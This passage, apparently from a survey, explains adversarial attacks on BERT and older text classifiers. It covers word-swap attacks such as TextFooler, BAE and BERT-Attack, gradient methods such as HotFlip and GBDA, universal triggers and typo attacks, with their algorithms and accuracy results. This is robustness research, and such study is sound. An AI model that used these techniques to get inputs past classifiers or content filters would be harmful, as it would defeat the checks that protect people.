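TextFooler then excludes stop words, very common words such as "the" and "when", from replacement because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar. The list in TextAttack's version also contains "no", "not", "never" and "nobody". The attack therefore can't replace some of the best-known cues in SNLI and in the warrant task, however heavily a model relies on them.

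Next, TextFooler goes through the remaining words from the most to the least important. For each one it does the following:

1. It collects up to 50 nearest neighbours of the word in a set of *counter-fitted* embeddings. These are word vectors that their makers adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Ordinary word vectors often place "good" close to "bad", because the two occur in similar sentences.
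2. It removes candidates with a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and removes those that lower the sentence-similarity score too far.
4. It runs the target model on the versions that are left. If any of them changes the prediction, TextFooler picks the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

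The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step and never revises an earlier choice. If it runs out of words to replace, the attack fails.

Here is an invented example, with invented probabilities. The review is "A warm, clever film with superb acting", and the model rates it positive with probability 0.94. Deleting the words that aren't stop words gives these scores:

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" without it | Importance |
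|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.41 | 1.06 |
| clever | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| warm | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| acting | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.01 |

Without "superb", the prediction changes to negative, so the second formula applies. The probability of "positive" falls by 0.53 and that of "negative" rises by 0.53, for a total of 1.06.

TextFooler starts with "superb". Suppose that the filters remove "superbly", which is an adverb, and leave three candidates. With "excellent" the probability of "positive" is 0.95, with "magnificent" 0.88 and with "tremendous" 0.62. None of them changes the prediction, so TextFooler keeps "tremendous" and moves on to "clever". There, "smart" gives 0.58, "cunning" 0.38 and "crafty" 0.31. The last two change the prediction to "negative". If "cunning" has the higher similarity score, TextFooler chooses it, even though "crafty" lowers the probability further. The result is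 "A warm, cunning film with tremendous acting". The attack has changed two of the seven words and run the model 14 times: once on the original, seven times for the deletions and six for the candidates.

### What TextFooler did to BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked standard BERT on 1,000 test examples from each dataset. The original accuracies below are for these samples, so some differ slightly from those for the full test sets.

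| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MNLI, matched | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 82.1% | 8.3% | 14.6% | 86 |

On MR, a change of 16.7% is three or four words in an average sentence. On AG News, the attack changed nine or ten words out of 43, a substantial edit. BERT was still more robust than the older networks in the same experiments. A recurrent network's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 3.1% on MR, and a convolutional network's fell from 89.2% to 0.0% on IMDB with only 3.5% of the words changed.

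For NLI, TextFooler edits only the hypothesis. The average SNLI hypothesis has eight words, so the attack usually needed only one or two replacements. But replacing one word can also change the correct answer, as changing "kid" to "girl" did, so the model may have been right in some of the cases counted as successes.

Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers judge examples made from 100 test sentences for each of two tasks, MR and SNLI. The judges gave the altered sentence the same label as the original in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. Average similarity, counting "similar" as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0, was 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. Grammar ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.22 to 4.01 on MR and from 4.50 to 4.27 on SNLI.

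Only the SNLI sentences came from attacks on BERT. The MR sentences came from attacks on the recurrent network, which took fewer changes to fool, so the 92% may be too high for MR examples that fool BERT. On SNLI, 15% of the labels did not match. Ordinary disagreement about NLI labels probably explains some of these mismatches, but the study doesn't separate it from real changes in the correct answer. Later evaluators asked more specific questions about individual replacements and gave much harsher judgments.

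### Which threshold did TextFooler use?

Jin and colleagues write that a candidate must have a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 to the word it replaces, but later analyses list 0.5. According to a comment in the source code of TextAttack, the program that Jin and colleagues released uses 0.5. The TextAttack version that later researchers ran also uses 0.5, and the published results probably come from that setting too. The lower threshold lets in many more distant "synonyms", because it allows an angle of up to 60 degrees between word vectors, compared with about 46 degrees for 0.7.

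The threshold for sentence similarity also appears as several different but equivalent values. The released program accepts an angle of up to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, between the two sentence vectors. It computes similarity as 1 minus this angle, so its threshold is 0.5. The usual formula first divides the angle by $\pi$, which gives $1 - 0.5/\pi \approx 0.841$, the value in TextAttack. As a cosine similarity, the threshold is $\cos 0.5 \approx 0.878$.

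Two details make this check weaker than it sounds. TextAttack's version compares 15-word windows and skips shorter texts, so the invented review above would not be checked. Like the pseudocode in the paper, it also compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so a text can drift away from the original in small steps. The check blocked some attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but not many. When Jin and colleagues removed it, BERT's after-attack accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI.

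### Other sources of replacement words

PWWS (Probability Weighted Word Saliency), an attack from 2019, takes its candidates from WordNet, a lexical database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. It also ranks the words differently. TextFooler may begin with a word that matters a great deal but has no damaging synonym. PWWS takes the best available replacement into account from the start. In the form that Yoo and colleagues tested, the score of a word is

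$$\big[F_y(x) - F_y(x_{i \to \text{unknown}})\big] \times \max_{c}\big[F_y(x) - F_y(x_{i \to c})\big].$$

The first factor, the *saliency*, is the drop in confidence when a symbol for an unknown word replaces word $i$. The second is the largest drop that any candidate $c$ can produce. Trying all the candidates in advance requires extra queries.

WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS draws on the lists for every sense. "Recommend" can mean to speak well of something or to push for it, so "I highly recommend it" may become "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee sorted 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in AG News stories to fool BERT. An automatic tool for identifying word senses classed only 20.2% as synonyms in the sense the story used, and 75.4% as synonyms in another sense.

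TextFooler's word vectors and WordNet ignore the rest of the sentence. BERT can take it into account because its pre-training taught it to predict words from their surroundings. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the pre-trained BERT to attack fine-tuned versions of it. The method ranks words by replacing each one with BERT's blank symbol. To find replacements, it gives the pre-trained BERT the sentence with nothing hidden and takes the most probable words at each position. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well, whereas leaving "cat" visible makes related words more probable. For sentiment tasks, the method also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, since BERT does not reliably tell them from synonyms.

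Rare words need an extra step because BERT's tokeniser splits them into pieces. For a word of $t$ pieces with $K$ suggestions per piece, BERT-Attack forms all $K^t$ combinations and ranks them by their plausibility under BERT. With 48 suggestions per piece, a two-piece word has 2,304 combinations.

On IMDB, BERT-Attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% with 4.4% of the words changed and 454 queries. This was a slightly larger drop than TextFooler caused, with fewer changes and well under half the queries. TextFooler was stronger when both attacks edited SNLI hypotheses, lowering BERT's accuracy to 4.0%, compared with 7.4% for BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues also had people classify 100 original and 100 altered texts each from IMDB and MNLI. The accuracy of the majority vote fell from 91% to 85% on IMDB and from 90% to 70% on MNLI. The drop on MNLI suggests that many of the altered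 pairs no longer fit their original labels or had become hard to interpret.

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks a word and uses BERT to predict replacements. (Chiang and Lee swap the descriptions of BAE and BERT-Attack.) The replacements are fluent but can reverse the meaning. In "the food was good", for example, BERT may well suggest "bad" for "good". BAE therefore filters the suggestions by sentence similarity and, for replacements, also by part of speech. It can also insert a new word next to an important one. In one example, BERT correctly rated "This film offers many delights and surprises" positive, but switched to negative for "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", although two of the three added words are plainly favourable.

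With replacement alone, BAE lowered BERT's accuracy on MR from 85.3% to 44.1%, while TextFooler lowered it further, to 30.7%. Against a recurrent network, BAE was slightly stronger than TextFooler. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that words proposed by BERT barely disturb the internal representations of a classifier that started out as BERT, but they don't test this directly. When BAE replaced a word and also inserted one beside it, BERT's accuracy fell to 19.2%.

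CLARE, another attack in this family, uses RoBERTa to fill the gaps and adds a third operation, merging. A merge replaces two neighbouring words with one gap, so "rather dull" could become "tedious". Insertions and merges change the length of a text, which makes the share of words changed harder to compare with that of an attack that only replaces words.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran four of these attacks on the same BERT classifier for AG News. They then repeated three of them, adding the word-similarity threshold of 0.5 that TextFooler already has.

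| Attack | Candidates | Constraints on similarity and amount | Success rate | With word similarity of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity 0.5, sentence similarity 0.878 | 85.0% | Already included |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | None | 65.0% | 16.4% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 suggestions from BERT, word visible | Sentence similarity 0.2, at most 40% of words | 79.4% | 20.7% |
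| BAE | 50 suggestions from BERT, word hidden | Sentence similarity 0.936 | 14.3% | 0.3% |

BERT-Attack and BAE are alike in most respects, and Hauser and colleagues attribute the gap between them largely to the sentence threshold. In the last column, one added rule about word similarity removed about three quarters of the successes of PWWS and BERT-Attack. The classifier was the same throughout, so a success rate of 79% or 21% depends partly on what the attacker counts as a fair replacement.

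### Other ways of searching

A greedy search can miss replacements that work only in combination. A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of altered texts. Yoo and colleagues re-implemented the version by Alzantot and colleagues with 60 texts and at most 20 rounds. Each round changes one randomly chosen word in every text and keeps the best replacement. It then combines pairs of texts, taking some replacements from each, and is more likely to pick the more damaging texts for pairing. *Particle swarm optimisation* also uses a population, but mixes each text with its own best version so far and the best version found across the population. Both methods need many more queries than a greedy search. *Beam search* is simpler. At every step it tries all single replacements and keeps the best few texts.

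To compare the methods fairly, Yoo and colleagues held the candidates and constraints fixed and changed only the search. The table gives each method's success rate against BERT on 500 MR sentences, with the average number of queries in brackets. HowNet is a lexicon that breaks words into basic units of meaning, and words with the same units are candidates to replace each other.

| Search method | Counter-fitted embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
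|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 17.6% (12) | 48.8% (49) | 53.4% (24) |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 17.0% (29) | 53.6% (59) | 54.0% (40) |
| Ranking as in PWWS | 21.0% (41) | 73.6% (205) | 58.2% (71) |
| Beam search, eight texts | 21.8% (175) | 81.2% (632) | 65.8% (303) |
| Genetic algorithm | 21.8% (516) | 80.0% (1,670) | 65.6% (1,063) |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% (2,413) | 82.4% (2,039) | 65.4% (2,078) |

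A better search helps, especially when there are many candidates to combine. But no search method exceeds 22% with the first set of candidates and constraints, while even a random order reaches 49% with the second. TextFooler's reputation also depends heavily on its settings, since its ranking and source of candidates reach only 17% in the first column, where the constraints are stricter than its own.

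Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than for the genetic attack, but the advantage came from TextFooler's looser constraints. In their paper on re-evaluation, Morris and colleagues noted that TextFooler accepted a word similarity of 0.5, while the genetic attack required 0.75. They ran both search methods against BERT on MR under TextFooler's constraints. The genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time, using 3,226 queries per text, and TextFooler's greedy search succeeded 91.1% of the time, using 77.

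All of these methods need the model's confidence scores. A real service may return only a label, and deleting words one at a time is then nearly useless because the label usually stays the same. *Hard-label* attacks instead replace many words at once until the model gives a wrong answer, then restore original words wherever the answer stays wrong. Some then swap the remaining replacements for closer synonyms. The final changes together keep the prediction wrong, but they don't show how much each word mattered in the original text.

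*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) introduces GAversary, a genetic attack that clearly shows the trade-off between an attack's success and how much it edits the text. GAversary picks the words to change at random and uses up to four words on either side to propose replacements. It places no constraint on part of speech or similarity of meaning. The paper compares it with BAE and A2T, an attack that ranks words by gradient, on MR, where BERT's accuracy before the attacks was 84.2%.

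| Attack | BERT's accuracy after the attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |

GAversary left BERT with about half the accuracy that BAE did, but it changed 50% more words and used twice as many queries. In one review, it changed "powerful, naturally dramatic" to "emphatic, naturally whopping". Because the three attacks differ in both their constraints and their search methods, the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the genetic algorithm. Singh and colleagues recommend GAversary where exposing weaknesses matters more than keeping the text natural. Their best result was against a convolutional network, whose accuracy fell from 76.8% to 5.8%. On AG News, BERT still classified 73.2% of the stories correctly after the attack.

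### What the importance ranking measures

Some researchers treat the rankings as evidence about BERT. Jin and colleagues connect the influence of a few keywords to Niven and Kao's finding that BERT relies on statistical cues. Li and colleagues had to change few words in long reviews, and they infer that the model's predictions depend on only a few words, which they consider unlike the way people read.

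There is good evidence that the ranking finds words that matter to the prediction. Jin and colleagues repeated their attack on BERT but selected the words to replace at random instead of by rank, keeping the share of changed words the same. The attack became much less effective, with after-attack accuracy rising from 11.5% to 68.3% on MR, from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG News and from 4.0% to 59.2% on SNLI.

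Yet in the experiments of Yoo and colleagues, random order did almost as well as ranking by deletion in two of the three MR settings, probably because their attack could continue until it had tried every word. On the much longer Yelp reviews, with HowNet candidates, ranking raised the success rate from 72.3% to 91.9%. When Li and colleagues attacked the least important words first, BERT's accuracy on MNLI still fell from 85.1% to 27.2%. Attacking the most important words first lowered it to 7.9% and changed only 8.8% of the words instead of 15.0%. Ranking therefore helps an attack cause an error with fewer changes, but the attack can often succeed without it. If BERT relied only on a few keywords, changing the other words should have done much less harm.

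The number of words an attack changes is a poor guide to how many the model used. In the invented review, "clever" had an importance of only 0.11, but replacing it changed the answer because replacing "tremendous" had already lowered the probability to 0.62. TextFooler measures each word's importance once, with all the other words in place, so its ranking misses such combined effects. Deleting a word also leaves odd sentences like "A warm, clever film with acting", and the odd phrasing may cause part of the drop in confidence.

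Even an accurate ranking would not show whether the model is using a shortcut. "Superb" ranked first in the invented review, and most readers would also give it as the main reason to call the review positive. A director's name with the same score of 1.06 would have been a strong sign of a shortcut. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the model's probabilities before and after the deletion, not the correct label of the shortened text. In the earlier NLI example "The differential will not grow", the word "not" would get a high importance score even if the model interpreted the sentence correctly.

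## Gradient search and triggers that work on any input

TextFooler ran BERT more than 1,000 times for an average IMDB review, because it can only measure a replacement's effect by testing it. A white-box attacker can estimate the effects of all replacements from a single gradient. The same calculation, averaged over many texts, can find a word that causes errors on almost any input. Such words give better evidence about shortcuts than edits to single texts do, because a word that works on so many inputs must exploit something general in the model.

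### Estimating the effect of a swap

Since there is usually no word exactly in the direction of the gradient, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient only to compare replacements that exist. Let $e$ be the embedding of the current word, $e'$ the embedding of a candidate, and $J$ the model's error on the correct label, with the rest of the text fixed. Near $e$, a straight line approximates the error:

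$$J(e') \approx J(e) + (e' - e)^{\top} \nabla_e J$$

Subtracting $J(e)$ gives the estimated effect of the swap:

$$\Delta J \approx (e' - e)^{\top} \nabla_e J$$

Here is an invented example with two-dimensional embeddings. The review is "A good film", the correct label is positive, and "good" has the embedding $(0.6, 0.2)$. Suppose the gradient of the error at that position is $(-2, 1)$, so the error grows when the first number falls or the second rises.

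| Candidate | Embedding $e'$ | $e' - e$ | Estimated change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.3, −0.1) | −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7 |
| decent | (0.4, 0.5) | (−0.2, 0.3) | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| fine | (0.1, 0.3) | (−0.5, 0.1) | 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1 |

The attacker would choose "fine". Scoring BERT's whole vocabulary at one position this way takes one forward pass, one backward pass to get the gradient, and 30,000 dot products, which take little compute. Trying each word piece in the model would take 30,000 forward passes.

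The estimate gets less accurate as the replacement word gets further from the original. "Fine" is further from "good" than "decent" is, so if the model's error curves in between, "decent" may increase the error more even when the estimate ranks "fine" higher. Attackers therefore usually keep several of the best candidates and run the model on those.

The formula also doesn't account for meaning, so it could select "terrible". Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked a classifier that reads single characters, but they also tried replacing whole words. They allowed only replacements that were close neighbours of the original word and had the same part of speech, and they left stop words alone. Under these rules they found 41 successful attacks with one or two changes against a convolutional sentiment classifier, 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly. In one, a scathing review calls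 "Enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" changed the prediction. A classifier that mostly adds up favourable words would behave like this, but 41 examples are limited evidence that this one does.

### GBDA: searching over probabilities

HotFlip moves from one word to another. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, avoid the jumps with a method called GBDA. For each position $i$ in the text, GBDA keeps a probability $\pi_{ij}$ for every token $j$ in the vocabulary, and it feeds the model a weighted average of their embeddings:

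$$\bar e_i = \sum_{j} \pi_{ij}\, e_j$$

The probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so ordinary gradient descent works on them. GBDA adjusts all positions together to lower three quantities: how strongly the model predicts the correct label, how improbable the text is under a language model, and how far its meaning is from the original's. Because the final text needs whole words, the method adds random noise that pushes each blend towards a single token. It then draws up to 100 texts from the probabilities and stops at the first one the model misclassifies.

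GBDA lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB, taking about 20 seconds per text. Unlike TextFooler, it can replace words such as "no". In one MNLI pair, the hypothesis says that there is "no assigned value" for pesticide concentrations in water. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the prediction moved from contradiction to entailment. But "no" had made the hypothesis a contradiction, so it was reasonable for the prediction to change.

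### One trigger for every input

A *universal trigger* is a short sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards one chosen answer when someone adds it to almost any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, look for the trigger $t_{\text{adv}}$ that minimises the model's average error on a wrong label $\tilde y$:

$$\arg\min_{t_{\text{adv}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde y, f(t_{\text{adv}}; t))\big]$$

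Here $t$ is a text from the dataset $\mathcal{T}$, $f$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error, and the semicolon means that the trigger goes in front of the text. The search works as follows:

1. Choose a length and start with a filler such as "the the the".
2. Put the trigger in front of a batch of texts that share a correct label, for example positive reviews.
3. Compute the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ at each trigger position and average it over the batch.
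4. For each position, list the tokens $e'$ with the lowest values of $(e' - e_{\text{adv}})^{\top} \nabla \mathcal{L}$. This is HotFlip's formula, but the attacker now wants a low value because $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error on the wrong label.
5. Going from left to right, run the model with the listed tokens, keep the best few sequences and repeat with new batches.

Step 5 is a beam search. It made little difference for classifiers, where Wallace and colleagues kept only one sequence at a time, but it helped a lot on question answering. They searched for triggers on development data and measured the results on separate test data.

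Their sentiment experiments used film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and a recurrent network. They banned sentiment words, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review might change its sentiment. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched on the same dataset with sentiment words available and found "sucks lifeless lifeless", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. This attack is stronger but reveals less, because a reader might also hesitate over a review that starts this way.

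### "Nobody" and the SNLI results

For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the hypothesis. They searched for these words with two networks, ESIM and the decomposable attention model, which compare the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis. The table shows results for the decomposable attention model.

| Correct label | Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Most common wrong answer |
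|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 89.5% | 0.2% | Contradiction (99.43%) |
| Entailment | championship | 89.5% | 0.1% | Neutral (98.4%) |
| Neutral | nobody | 79.7% | 8.5% | Contradiction (91.5%) |
| Neutral | sleeping | 79.7% | 15.8% | Contradiction (84.0%) |
| Contradiction | joyously | 84.8% | 70.9% | Neutral (29.0%) |
| Contradiction | inspiring | 84.8% | 65.8% | Neutral (31.3%) |

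Some of these edits are questionable tests. "Nobody a woman makes a purchase" is not a sentence, but a reader who had to interpret it might well take it as a denial. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes the same problem in a trigger search on RoBERTa, a BERT-style model, fine-tuned to decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. The most powerful triggers were often words such as "not", "neither" and "nowhere", which changed the claim so that the model's new answer was correct. The remedy was to add a model of sentence similarity to the search. "Championship" is a more convincing trigger than "nobody" because it denies nothing and hardly adds any detail a reader could understand.

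Contradiction examples were much harder to attack. Accuracy on them fell by an average of 8 points for ESIM, 18 for the decomposable attention model and 19 for the same model with pre-trained ELMo embeddings. Wallace and colleagues suspect the overlap heuristic is the reason, since a fixed word can't increase the overlap between a particular premise and hypothesis. That may explain why triggers rarely produce "entailment", but not why they rarely turn contradictions into "neutral", when "championship" did so to nearly all entailment examples.

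Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, propose that contradictions already contain strong giveaway words, which a trigger adds to but does not remove. In their count, the five words most closely tied to contradiction occur 312 times, compared with 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. This explanation fits both cases, but so would the possibility that the models detect many real conflicts between premise and hypothesis. Removing the giveaway words before adding the trigger could separate the two explanations, but neither paper reports such an experiment.

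### Do the triggers match the clues in the data?

Wallace and colleagues checked the triggers against pointwise mutual information (PMI), the score that Gururangan and colleagues had used to find clues in SNLI. A word that occurs just twice could reach the maximum score by chance, so Wallace and colleagues added 100 to every count before computing the scores.

They then ranked all the words in SNLI hypotheses for each label. "Nobody" came first for contradiction, and all ten of the contradiction triggers they list were in the top 3%. Eight of the ten neutral triggers were in the top 2%, though "adoptive" was only at the 27th percentile. For entailment, only half were in the top 5%, and "conspicuous" was at the 22nd percentile. The match is weakest for entailment, the label that triggers hardly ever produced, as one would expect if triggers work through these associations.

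Such a match could still be a coincidence of the search, so Wallace and colleagues also ran a more important test in the other direction. Without any search, they took words from the data that scored high for contradiction and put them in front of entailed hypotheses. The accuracy of the decomposable attention model fell to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". The objection to "nobody" also applies to "no", but not to "tv", which lowered accuracy the most. As with HANS, the researchers could predict both the error and its direction, which is strong evidence that the model had learned a shortcut.

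### Finding triggers without data

Gradient search can also recover these associations from a trained model alone. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) start with a row of "the" and use gradients to replace the words until the model is as confident as possible of one label. For a positive review, this produces strings such as "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". They call these strings *class impressions* and use them in place of real texts when searching for triggers.

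The search used 400 generated examples for SNLI, where the earlier method used 9,000 real ones, and again found "nobody", which lowered ESIM's accuracy on entailment from about 91% to 0.06%. It also found "mars", "monkeys" and "zebras". Singla and colleagues infer that models represent their labels partly through artefacts in the data. Their figures support a moderate version of this claim. Their example words are above the 98th PMI percentile, but all words in the SNLI class impressions average between the 68th and 71st percentiles, while random words would average about the 50th.

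### Question answering: where word counts fall short

SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and a model answers each one by selecting a stretch of the paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and searched for surrounding words that would make BiDAF, a recurrent model, select it. To test whether word associations could explain the results, they also built triggers from the words that most typically surround correct answers to each type of question. They made 20 of these at random for each type and kept the best.

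| Question type | False answer alone | With high-PMI words | With searched words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

The percentages show how often the model gave exactly the false answer. High-PMI words helped noticeably only for "who" questions. Some words in the successful triggers never occur near a correct answer of the relevant type in the data. Word order also mattered, since shuffling the words around the false answer in a "why" trigger lowered its average success from 31.6% to 1.7%.

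Another shortcut may explain part of the effect. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, the triggers worked on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. They conclude that the model strongly favours any answer of the right type. But "where?" alone has no correct answer, so "new york" is as good a response as any other place. The result shows that the model considers the type of answer, but it doesn't show how much the model ignores the rest of a complete question.

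### Triggers on BERT-style models

All the SNLI and SQuAD results above come from models with older designs than BERT's. Verma and Agarwal repeated the SNLI attack on a small version of ELECTRA, which has BERT's architecture but a different pre-training task. They found the triggers on ESIM and applied them to ELECTRA, and also tried random words from the SNLI vocabulary.

| Correct label | No added word | Random word | Trigger |
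|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2% | 71.2% | 25.8% |
| Neutral | 86.7% | 84.0% | 25.8% |
| Contradiction | 91.1% | 91.6% | 83.6% |

The pattern is the same as for the older models, though the drops are smaller, perhaps because the triggers were made for another model. The random words are a valuable control that the original SNLI experiments lack. On entailment examples, a random word lowered accuracy by 19 points, so a good part of the 64-point drop from triggers may come from adding any word at all. On neutral examples, a random word lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, while a trigger lowered it by 61, mostly by changing the answer to "contradiction". "Cats", one of the triggers for neutral examples, occurs with contradiction 96% of the time in SNLI. ELECTRA had evidently learned some of the same clues as the older models.

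Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, roughly estimated how much such clues matter in a fine-tuned BERT. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on legal text, to spot unfair clauses in terms of service. An eight-token trigger found by gradient search lowered its accuracy on unfair clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%. The eight words with the highest PMI for "fair" lowered it only to about 76%. Eight words chosen by *local mutual information*, which gives more weight to frequent words, lowered it to about 60%. Words chosen by simple counts therefore produced at most about a third of the drop caused by the gradient-search trigger. The rest might come from combinations of words that such counts miss, or from a weakness unrelated to the labels.

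A comparison of architectures supports the same conclusion, but it is easy to misread. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked a convolutional network (CNN), a recurrent network (LSTM) and a network with a single attention layer. The table shows how often Wallace and colleagues' trigger search produced the chosen wrong label on the Stanford sentiment data, Yelp and AG News. GloVe is a set of pre-trained word vectors, with one vector per word regardless of context.

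| Classifier | Source of word vectors | Stanford | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Learned with the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM | Learned with the task | 53% | 55% | 30% |
| Attention layer | Learned with the task | 43% | 15% | 2% |
| Attention layer | GloVe | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Attention layer | BERT, not fine-tuned | 16% | 10% | 0% |

Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that attention makes a model rely less on clues in the training data. The triggers for the other two networks included "quickinfo", apparently a leftover from web links, which occurs 1,813 times in AG News and only in business stories. But the attention network's trigger for "negative" on Yelp included "restrain", although only 8 of its 41 uses are in negative reviews. When tried one at a time, the five highest-PMI words in the Stanford data never fooled the attention network but fooled the CNN in 10%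 to 50% of cases.

But the same attention layer failed completely on the Stanford data when it used GloVe vectors, so attention alone does not protect a model. None of these classifiers was a fine-tuned BERT, either. Li, Liu and colleagues kept BERT's parameters fixed so that it could not pick up clues from the labelled data, which it might do during fine-tuning.

Fine-tuned BERT models are vulnerable to added words. Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, attacked a BERT trained to score how relevant a document is to a search query. Adding three well-chosen tokens was enough on average to move a passage from the bottom half of 100 candidates into the top three, or from the top half into the last few places. The promoting tokens often included words from the query, which could reasonably raise a passage's score. The demoting tokens were stranger, with "acceptable" appearing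 often for unrelated queries. Adding the five most frequent demoting tokens to highly ranked documents pushed them down by 83 places on average.

Wang and colleagues found that the recurring words, such as "acceptable", were rare in the collection and did not have high mutual information with relevance, but they do not identify why the words recur. The explanation that worked for SNLI does not fit, since it predicts that "acceptable" would be common in irrelevant documents. The words meet one condition for a shortcut, because the model clearly responds to them, but they lack the correlation with a label.

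Some triggers may get their influence from pre-training. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) reports triggers for RoBERTa classifiers that answer by filling in a blank. Many look like leftover text from web pages, such as "Email Cancel Send", and the paper attributes them to uncleaned training text. On IMDB, three-word triggers succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 6% for random words, though results varied widely between runs. If a word gets its influence from pre-training, counting how often it occurs with each label in the fine-tuning data won't reveal that influence.

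## Misspellings and BERT's word pieces

An attacker can also misspell a few of the words already in the text. Readers can usually tell which word was meant, so the correct label is less often in doubt than after a synonym swap or an added trigger. BERT often changes its answer anyway, largely because of how its tokeniser splits words into pieces.

### What one wrong letter changes

BERT's tokeniser works through a word from left to right, each time taking the longest piece in its vocabulary that fits. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, give these results for the standard BERT:

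| Spelling | Word pieces |
|---|---|
| robustness | robust, ness |
| robustnesss | robust, ness, s |
| inspird (for "inspire") | ins, pi, rd |

The extra letter in "robustnesss" adds a piece but leaves the first two unchanged. The typo in "inspird" changes the split more. No piece in the vocabulary matches the whole string or its first four, five or six letters, so the tokeniser uses "ins" as the first piece. Sun and colleagues describe the result as completely different from the original.

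BERT looks up each piece's embedding by its number in the vocabulary, not its spelling. Misspelling "inspire" as "inspird" therefore replaces the vector for "inspire" with the vectors for "ins", "pi" and "rd", rather than altering it slightly. Each extra piece also moves every later word along by one position, which changes the position embeddings. The later layers can sometimes use the context to compensate, but nothing in the design guarantees it.

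Older classifiers that used whole words gave every string outside their dictionary the same "unknown" vector. Almost any typo produces such a string. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, point out that there are about eight billion possible seven-letter strings, while a typical dictionary has at most 50,000 words. An attacker therefore gains little by trying a different typo in the same word. Against BERT, each new misspelling can produce a different sequence of pieces, so the attacker can try many and keep the most damaging one.

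### Where attackers put the typos

HotFlip began with single characters, but needed the model's gradients. Gao and colleagues' attack, DeepWordBug, needs only its confidence scores. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, describe an attack with a version for each situation. The two attacks use similar edits:

| Edit | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Computer → Comptuer | foolish → fooilsh |
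| Delete a letter | Computer → Compter | foolish → folish |
| Insert a character | Computer → Comnputer | foolish → f oolish |
| Replace a letter | Computer → Computnr | foolish → fo0lish |

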